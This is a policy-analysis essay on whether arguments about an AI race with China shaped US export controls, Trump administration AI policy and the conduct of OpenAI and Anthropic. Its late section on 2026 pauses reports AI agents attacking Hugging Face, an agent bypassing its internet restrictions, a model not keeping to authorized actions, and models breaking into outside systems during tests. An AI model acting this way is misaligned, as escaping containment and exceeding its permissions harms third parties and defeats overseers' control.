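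Government oversight of AI grew after Sacks resigned in March. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that a June order aimed to give officials more visibility into AI models before release. Over the summer the commerce secretary told Anthropic to take down two of its most powerful systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director*. Sacks may have been holding such measures back. But officials had a reason to act whoever was advising them, because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks that spring.

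Sacks had not entirely left. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* notes that Sacks still co-chairs the science and technology council, and he is an outside participant in Clayton's task force. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reports that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. By early December, AI companies and the government were discussing how to carry out the safety accord they had signed in September, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

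### Junior staff

The Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy also funds, placed people working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. Transformer lists the fellowship among the organisations close to Biden's advisers but names no decision that a fellow changed. An office that accepts a fellow may already care about AI risk, so its later support for regulation would be weak evidence of the fellow's influence.

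Fellowships would be easier to study than senior appointments, because there are more of them and congressional offices do similar work. An investigator could compare offices that received a fellow with offices that wanted one but lost the candidate to somebody else. For each office, she would collect the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from the two years before and the two years after the placements. If only the offices with fellows began using a proposal from the programme's training materials, the fellows' influence would be a better explanation than selection. She could run the same comparison on offices that hired people from AI companies, using the companies' lobbying papers in place of the training materials.

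## Race arguments in United States AI policy

A list of a president's advisers does not show whether their arguments changed his decisions. Comparing decisions by two administrations offers a test of the race rationale. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. From January 2025, the Trump administration used much the same language about winning to justify undoing Biden's rules for AI developers and, later, letting China buy more powerful chips.

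### Dating the 2022 controls

Liu's article in Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that the United States was not ready for this competition and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department's controls began taking effect on 7 October 2022, so officials had heard the general race argument in time to act on it.

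A narrower version of the race argument holds that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting and decisive advantage. This is itself a strategic model, because it makes each country's best policy depend on how close its rival is to AGI. Liu writes that concern about AGI partly drove the controls, but that these ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls were issued. Only officials who held this view before then could have acted on it when they wrote the controls.

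A few officials probably had AGI in mind when the Biden administration introduced export controls in 2022. ChinaTalk describes a small White House team that moved early on the controls because it understood scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably with more computing power. Ben Buchanan, a member of the team, said in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein, that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. He was speaking in March 2025, when AGI had become a common subject, and may have been attributing a later concern to the team's thinking in 2022.

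### What the rule gives as its reasons

The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives three grounds for the controls: China's military modernization, its weapons of mass destruction, and its use of AI to monitor its own citizens. It mentions China's goal for 2030 but not AGI or a race.

The text also quotes an American intelligence assessment that China was building nuclear missiles able to survive an attack and strike back, and gives this as a reason to withhold chipmaking equipment. The drafters used deterrence theory's term, "second-strike capability", but objected to China having that capability, although under the theory of mutual assured destruction both sides should have it.

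The rule's failure to mention AGI is weak evidence that concern about AGI did not influence it. Export control law directs the government to restrict help with nuclear explosives and missiles, so lawyers had good reason to write about weapons whatever their superiors were thinking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an update issued a year later, still cited military modernization as its justification, although key officials had grown more worried about AGI by then, according to Transformer. If officials worried about AGI would have left it out of the rule 90% of the time, and other officials always would have, its absence would lower a prior probability of 0.3 that AGI mattered to only 0.28.

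### Weapons, trade or a lead?

Participants give different accounts of the controls' purpose. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that when officials justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before considering very powerful AI. He says that justification was entirely true. But he was describing the case officials made, and they could have believed all of it while caring more about something else.

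In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an October 2022 interview, Wolf, a former export control official, pointed to a speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Wolf said that Congress had never defined national security beyond its traditional military meaning, and that Sullivan extended it to technologies that multiply a country's strength, such as high-end computing and AI. Sullivan also wanted the United States to keep as large a lead as possible. This is a race argument, and Sullivan made it before the chip controls were issued. But work on the controls had begun in 2021, so he may have been explaining a decision that was already well advanced.

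Sullivan probably did not adopt the AGI model in 2022. The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* describes AI as a fairly small part of his work for most of his four years in office. CSET analyst Helen Toner told podcast host Wiblin that people had agreed very little on the goal of the controls. She said "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, and a policy that would hurt China could win support without a clear aim. Her account is credible partly because several of the policy's designers had come from her institute.

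The controls cost American exporters sales, so a wish to protect those companies explains little. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, the Commerce official Alan Estevez recalls that the White House pushed to restrict more items while his department, which is responsible for economic growth, wanted a narrower list. Keeping China from building a competing chip industry is a more plausible economic motive. The limits on equipment fit that motive, but they also fit the military explanation.

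The officials may also have been continuing a policy they inherited. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion dates the turn against China to Trump's first term, when strategy documents began to treat China as the only country able to displace the United States, and sees Biden's policy as a continuation.

Race reasoning, in the broad sense of wanting to stay ahead of a military rival, very probably influenced the controls, since there would have been little reason to impose them without it. But this is nearly the same as the military explanation, so showing that it had influence does little to show that any model of AI did. The evidence that reasoning about a race to AGI influenced the controls is much weaker. Buchanan called the controls justified without it, and if his colleagues would also have approved them without it, it had no influence on the main decision. It may have influenced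 their scope. Early drafts could show whether officials based the performance limits on what is needed to train a large AI model or to simulate a warhead.

### The turn after January 2025

David Sacks cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's AI order, but DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the argument came too late to have influenced the decision. The Republican platform had already promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and its passage on AI did not mention China.

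The AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on the race far more openly. It opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this race to the one to the Moon (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The plan told agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state regulation, promote exports of American AI, and buy more AI themselves, especially for the military. It also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Removing those references would do nothing to beat China, so at least part of the plan used the race to justify existing preferences.

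A clearer case is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to put AI into many military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI does not fully share its users' goals. He weighed safety against speed and chose speed because of a rival, though he might have done so without one, since armed forces usually want new equipment quickly.

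After lifting its 2025 ban on selling China one of Nvidia's chips, the administration loosened its export rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. From January 2026 officials would judge each application individually. The stated reason was the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which was broadly what Biden's officials had wanted too.

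The conditions on the chip sales are better evidence of the race rationale's influence than the slogan is. China could receive no more than half as many of a given chip as American customers had, exporters had to show that American orders would not be delayed, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. A government interested only in revenue would have little reason to tie China's share to America's. The race rationale may therefore have shaped the terms of the sales even if Trump allowed them for trade reasons. The limits could also have been a concession to members of Congress who opposed any sales.

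### Can one argument cause opposite policies?

Biden's officials cited competition with China as a reason to withhold chips, and Trump's cited it as a reason to sell them. The argument may still have influenced both policies, because a premise can cause action without determining which action. Two governments that fear invasion may respond differently, one by fortifying its border and the other by joining an alliance, and perhaps neither would have acted without the fear. But if officials would have talked about winning whichever policy they chose, their talk is little evidence of whether the argument influenced them, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

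An investigator therefore has to apply the counterfactual test to each decision separately. The United States would not have imposed chip controls in 2022 without the rivalry, but Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order anyway. He might also have allowed the chip sales in the January 2026 rule without the rivalry, but on different terms.

A stronger reply is that the two administrations held different models of winning. In one, the race ends at AGI, so anything that slows the rival helps. In the other, winning means that, in Sacks's words, "the world runs on the American technology stack", the chips and software AI depends on. Sriram Krishnan, Trump's adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Liu observes that the case for cutting off China's chips starts to fall apart if the race does not end at AGI. If each administration acted on its own model, its conduct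 should match the policies that follow from it.

| Decision | Advice if AGI is the finish line | Advice if winning means spreading American technology | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to China | Refuse | Sell, to keep Chinese developers dependent | Banned one chip, lifted the ban, then allowed the H200 but nothing better |
| Foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Restrict | Welcome as customers | Restricted in November 2026 |
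| Winning foreign markets | Secondary | Essential | Promoted exports |

The match is poor on the most important row. A government consistently following Sacks's model would not have banned the chip in 2025 or withheld the best chips afterwards. The model of spreading American technology also doesn't lead to a single policy. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design Biden's controls, told ChinaTalk that there are separate races to reach the frontier, to spread technology globally and to adopt it. He cites the race to spread technology as another reason for export controls.

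The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that Trump said of two officials at odds over chips in November 2026 that one wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both views were acceptable. He was describing a disagreement between people rather than a doctrine. If he sees the dispute this way, he may choose between them for reasons that have little to do with either official's strategic model.

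### Talks, a voluntary accord and new chip rules

By the summer of 2026 the government was restricting American developers as well as Chinese ones. In an order of 2 June, Trump praised the country for not stifling AI with regulation, but he also asked companies to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic blog critical of both the safety and race narratives, describes the order as schizophrenic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the ban on 30 June. A government that fully accepted the race rationale would have been reluctant to take a leading American product off the market for over two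 weeks.

In September Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first session was due by November. The two governments' statements, reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the same arrangement, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

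Trump did not slow American development in return. At the summit covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days after his summit remark, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that under the accord the companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

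Trump's refusal to put brakes on AI is weak evidence that the race rationale influenced him, because he already disliked regulation and gave up nothing by refusing. He would probably have preferred a voluntary accord to a law with or without the race rationale. The talks show that the rationale did not rule out cooperation, at least where neither side had to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would exchange methods of testing models before release, but he did not propose that either should release fewer models.

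The rule of 16 November is more informative because it caused diplomatic friction. It came just before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi, and China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also formally cancelled Biden's system of country tiers for chip exports.

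CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's aim as stopping companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". The 2022 rule was justified by concerns about particular military and surveillance uses. Denying a rival the ability to train advanced models at all is much closer to the AGI model, and legal caution would normally keep that aim out of an official text. But the administration was also responding to a scandal: Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier over his ties to a businesswoman at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department made a point of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Their drafts could show whether the work began before the scandal.

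After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own chips. If he is right about the orders, selling chips was not keeping China dependent on American technology, whether or not that theory influenced the decision to sell.

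### Did industry sell the race?

Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell argue in a forthcoming paper that technology companies used the race to obtain contracts, lighter regulation and limits on competitors. Transformer summarizes their evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a safety bill would let China take the lead.

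These examples show that officials heard the argument from people who stood to profit from it, but not that the argument worked. Liu gives an official's reaction to only one such exchange. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up, and one of them concluded that it was a sales pitch.

The companies also wanted different policies. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and both spoke of American leadership. The Internet Governance Project recounts that in July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, signed by more than 100 companies, against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately warning officials that Chinese developers were copying American models. Lobbying may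 explain why officials listened to one company instead of another, but the industry was not pushing in one direction on chips. It was more united against state regulation, so its influence there is more plausible.

Officials may instead have been responding to real competition. China announced its AI ambitions in 2017, before most of the lobbying that Liu describes, and Chinese developers released several strong models in the summer of 2026. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having but deny that there is a race to win. They argue that ideas spread too quickly for a lead to last, citing DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's new type of reasoning model within four months. Their best counterexample is the machinery for making advanced chips, where a lead has lasted for decades. That supports controlling chips and equipment better than it supports cutting safety rules to move faster. Officials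 can therefore respond to a real competitor and still, with companies' encouragement, choose policies that the competition doesn't justify.

### What Chinese documents say

If China were also racing towards AGI, American officials could have reached the finish-line model by watching China, without help from strategists or companies. The published record offers little evidence of such a race. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on applying AI across the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

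A government might leave its most important project out of a published plan, just as Soviet military texts were a poor guide to what Soviet leaders believed. Behaviour is better evidence, and Liu reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise control of computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. However, Liu is a critic of the race narrative and draws on analysts who share that view. The 2017 plan does set a competitive goal, so the documents are evidence against a shared race to AGI but not against rivalry.

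American rhetoric may be changing the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai soon after the release of the Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could create one, which would be a case of Barnesian performativity. One remark at a meeting doesn't show that this has happened. Xi was still calling in November for the two countries to guard against AI's risks together, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

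### Formal models in the record

No formal model of an AI race appears in the reasons given for the 2022 controls or the January 2026 rule, or in these participants' accounts. Officials used verbal models of a finish line or a technology stack, and no official is on record working out an equilibrium.

One policy, the June 2026 order, matches Armstrong and colleagues' warning about publishing every developer's capabilities. Agencies would test the most capable models, but the testing process would be classified, so rivals would not learn the results. The match is probably a coincidence. The National Security Agency helps run the reviews, which look for the ability to attack computer systems, and it would keep such results secret even if nobody had ever modelled an AI race.

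The clearest link between a strategist's paper and a decision-maker is outside government. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to keep pace. He called this an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from RAND.

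## Race arguments and the conduct of AI developers

Amodei credited a RAND draft, which shows that a strategist's idea reached the head of an AI company. But Anthropic might have behaved the same way without it, because AI developers also want to make money, and much of what they would do to win a race is good for business too. To separate the two motives, an investigator can compare a developer's stated reasons with the reasons that best predict what it did when acting on them was expensive.

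### What each motive predicts

Suppose a developer could release a powerful AI today with an 80% chance that nothing goes badly wrong. Six more months of testing would raise this to 90%, but a rival would release first with probability q. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the developer counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. It values a rival's success at 0.5 and thinks the rival's AI has a 60% chance of going well. Releasing today is worth 0.8, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q. Waiting is better if q is below one in six.

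A developer that sincerely accepts the race rationale should therefore slow down when it is clearly ahead and speed up when a rival is catching up. It should also want a verifiable limit that binds its rivals, because such a limit brings q close to zero, and it should be willing to lose some revenue to get one.

A company that wants only profit may make the same calculation. If coming second would earn it 0.3 of the prize and a disaster would ruin it, it too will test for longer when no rival is close. The two motives can still lead to different choices, because a company loses sales by waiting even when it has no rivals. If six months of lost sales are worth 0.15 of the prize, waiting is worth at most 0.75, which is less than releasing today, so the company releases today however far ahead it is.

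| Situation | What the race rationale predicts | What a profit motive predicts | Does the conduct separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is close | Hurry | Hurry | No |
| The developer is clearly ahead | Spend the lead on safety | Keep selling | Yes |
| Rivals offer a verified limit | Accept, even at a cost | Accept if it hurts rivals more | Only if the limit is costly |
| A trustworthy rival is about to win | Stop competing, perhaps help | Keep competing | Yes |

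Talk about a race is poor evidence of either motive, because such talk can itself be profitable. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, the journalist Brian Merchant argues that the prospect of AGI helps OpenAI attract investors, customers and staff.

### The founders' emails

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later sued the company. The case made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI (2024) published a selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, so a historian should assume that OpenAI left out emails that helped his case.

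Race reasoning appears in emails from around the time of OpenAI's founding. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The following February Musk told a colleague that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In the race model's terms, he had high enmity. The emails were private and came before OpenAI had anything to sell, though Altman was courting a donor and may have chosen the argument most likely to move him. Even so, OpenAI would probably not have been founded in that form, or at that time, without the fear of Google.

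The later decision to seek profit is a harder case. On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that building AGI would take large amounts of capital. The next day Musk told his co-founders that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and they agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". The founders were already discussing the change, so the race with China did not start it.

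Sutskever's main argument in the email was that slow computers would make AGI impossible however clever the researchers were, which would have applied even if OpenAI had no rivals. The same email set the aims of having the best results every year and nearly matching Google's computing power. The race with Google therefore explains OpenAI's hurry better than it explains its need for money.

The founders then spent weeks negotiating over shares and control. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that the prospect of making money within a few years had been steering their choices. This admission deserves considerable weight because they made it privately to people who could check it. But in the same email they objected to giving Musk control because he might become an AGI dictator, even though saying so risked losing his money. Fear that the wrong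 person would win the race to AGI influenced whom they would work with, and they bargained harder or softer depending on the return they hoped for.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also reported that people were willing to donate but that there was a much larger appetite for investing. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced a company in which investors could earn a capped return. The larger appetite for investing is enough to explain this change, even if race arguments had no influence.

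OpenAI was still using the race rationale when it published the emails. In a post about a lawsuit over its corporate structure, it wrote that it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI.

### A promise to stop, and a pitch for money

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger it gave was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

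No company interested only in profit would want to keep this promise, so keeping it would be strong evidence of sincerity. The promise also resembles one of the remedies Armstrong and colleagues propose, merging competing projects. But Brockman's email shows that the founders were already worried about a close race, and people can think of joining forces without a model.

The promise is hard to check because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since Transformer reports that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found it. OpenAI has gone on competing with Anthropic, but an outsider can't tell whether it ignored the promise or never thought Anthropic was about to build AGI first.

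Altman's pitch to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is easier to judge, because he made a factual claim. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that he repeated the story from 2017 onwards and, when officials asked for his source, said, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that the agencies found no evidence of the project. Both accounts appear to rest on the New Yorker article discussed in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, so they amount to one source.

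One official dismissed the story as a sales pitch, but the emails suggest it may have been more than that. When Musk forwarded the article about China, Brockman answered with a three-step plan for OpenAI that ended in an undated "government project". The founders were discussing China and government backing among themselves, with nobody to impress. Altman may have believed in the danger and still exaggerated what he knew. Whether or not he believed in it, the pitch is evidence that he tried to influence officials with a race argument, and at least one of them checked his story and was not persuaded.

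### Anthropic puts the race into a rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first document in which an AI company set out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

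The new rules concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that capable, and only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has contained the risk, it will also delay until it has matched them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it but may not wait.

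Anthropic's promise is close to what the race rationale predicts. The developer slows down when it is ahead, is careful when everyone else is, and otherwise keeps going. The promise can even help produce cooperation, because a rival that becomes more careful knows that Anthropic has promised to follow.

In practice the conditions would rarely be met. If four serious competitors each have an independent 60% chance of being able to prove that their models are safe, the chance that all four can is 0.6⁴, or 13%. The other route to a delay requires evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which rivals have strong reasons to hide. A company that wanted to drop its promise while still sounding cautious could have written the same rule.

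### Reasoning or rationalization?

The best evidence that Anthropic was sincere about its race argument is that the argument dates back to 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the exception for competitors through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the exception became the centre of the policy.

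Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the research organisation METR recommended such an escape clause when it introduced these policies in 2023. He had helped METR develop the idea, and later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. The race reasoning therefore predates the decision by more than two years. However, METR had asked more of a company that used the clause. The company was supposed to have exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation, and to tell the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

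The timing of the rewrite points the other way. The old policy's next level required protecting models against government-backed spies. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise shortly before it was likely to become burdensome. By its own account, the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains those words.

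The stated reasons for the change also vary. The policy cites the collective action problem. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky wrote that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. One flaw was that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Karnofsky also wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem at all, and he doubts that other developers would slow down even if Anthropic did.

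These reasons are compatible, and an organisation with thousands of staff will have more than one. But Kaysen noticed the same pattern in McNamara's missile plans, where the numbers stayed the same while the arguments for them changed. Here, every argument supports ending the promise to pause.

In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another pointed to the executives' financial interest in the company. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and begun the process of going public. Karnofsky replied that he had expected fundamental changes from the start and had always written about escape clauses. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many observers now expect Anthropic to make some effort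 on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

The record before 2026 is better than that expectation implies. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the theft of its models and their use in making chemical or biological weapons. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says it did this unilaterally and at reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become so resistant to misuse without something like the policy, because the work needed many departments with other priorities. So Anthropic will accept a moderate burden for safety when its rivals don't. It has not shown that it will accept a large one, and the old promise never tested this.

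Williams and Freund doubted all along that Anthropic would have paused. If they are right, race reasoning influenced the wording of the 2026 policy more than it influenced what the company was going to do. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, Anthropic's assumption that its rivals would be less careful will have helped make them less careful, which would be Barnesian performativity.

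### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of the rewrite, both companies had stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026).

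On 20 September an agent in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do.

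Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was clearly ahead. On 7 September their best models were tied on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By the end of the month Anthropic's newest model led, while OpenAI was holding back its own. A developer that strictly followed the race rationale would have released its model.

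So competition does not prevent a developer from pausing alone. It may still prevent longer pauses, because Anthropic's policy was about delays that might last for years, and these pauses lasted for weeks or affected one product. In the arithmetic above, a delay of two weeks hardly changes q. The pauses also served the companies' interests, because a developer whose agents escape from their test environment can't trust its test results and may have to repeat the training anyway.

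The incidents explain the timing of the pauses well. Each pause followed a particular failure, covered the kind of work that had failed, and was supposed to end when the company had better safeguards. But fear of legal liability would have led to pauses on nearly the same dates, because the incidents that revealed technical faults also harmed people who might sue.

Pressure from regulators is hard to rule out as a cause of the August pause. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI in September, too late to have caused it. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had begun looking into the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Internal messages from late July could show whether lawyers or engineers first proposed stopping.

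### Calls to slow down together

In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project calls this incoherent because it would need China's cooperation, while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The two positions can be compatible if a lead in AI gives the Americans time to negotiate, but Chinese officials may be less willing to accept limits from a rival that is trying to hold them back.

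On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised to match it. Ten days later Anthropic released its next model. This conduct is what one would expect from a developer that would slow down only with others, but also from a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little, since evaluators reduce a company's privacy somewhat and barely slow its work.

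Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that he implied no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. If companies can delay when they find a problem, competition is a weaker excuse than Anthropic's policy suggests. But his argument applies only to problems that a company notices and is willing to pay to fix. Without an industry-wide slowdown, Meta would also avoid a limit it did not choose.

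An agreement that required its members to give something up would be better evidence than any of these statements. The White House accord of September might have become such an agreement, but in early December the companies and the government were still discussing how to carry it out.

### Measuring safety against rivals' progress

A handful of episodes can't establish a pattern, so an investigator would need a table with one row for each major AI model. It would list the days between the end of training and release, the staff and computing power used for safety tests, and the gap between the developer and its nearest rival at the time. If developers behave as the race model predicts, safety testing should shrink as the gap narrows.

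The best test of whether competition makes developers cut testing short would use surprise releases. When a rival releases an unexpectedly strong model, as DeepSeek did in January 2025, other developers are already testing models on schedules they set beforehand. If they shorten those schedules in the following weeks, competition is the likely cause. Researchers would need the planned dates, though, and companies rarely publish those or their spending on safety. Testing can also get shorter because the tools improve. And a developer that expected the rival's release would have hurried already, so researchers would underestimate the effect of competition.

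Changes to published policies are easier to collect. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It says the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the dangers in question did not depend on such people. Both changes made the rules easier to meet around the time they began to constrain the company, although Anthropic gave technical reasons and did not mention competitors.

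Other changes strengthened safety practices. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic's first one. Competition for reputation may have raised standards in these areas, even though competition for speed was lowering them in others.

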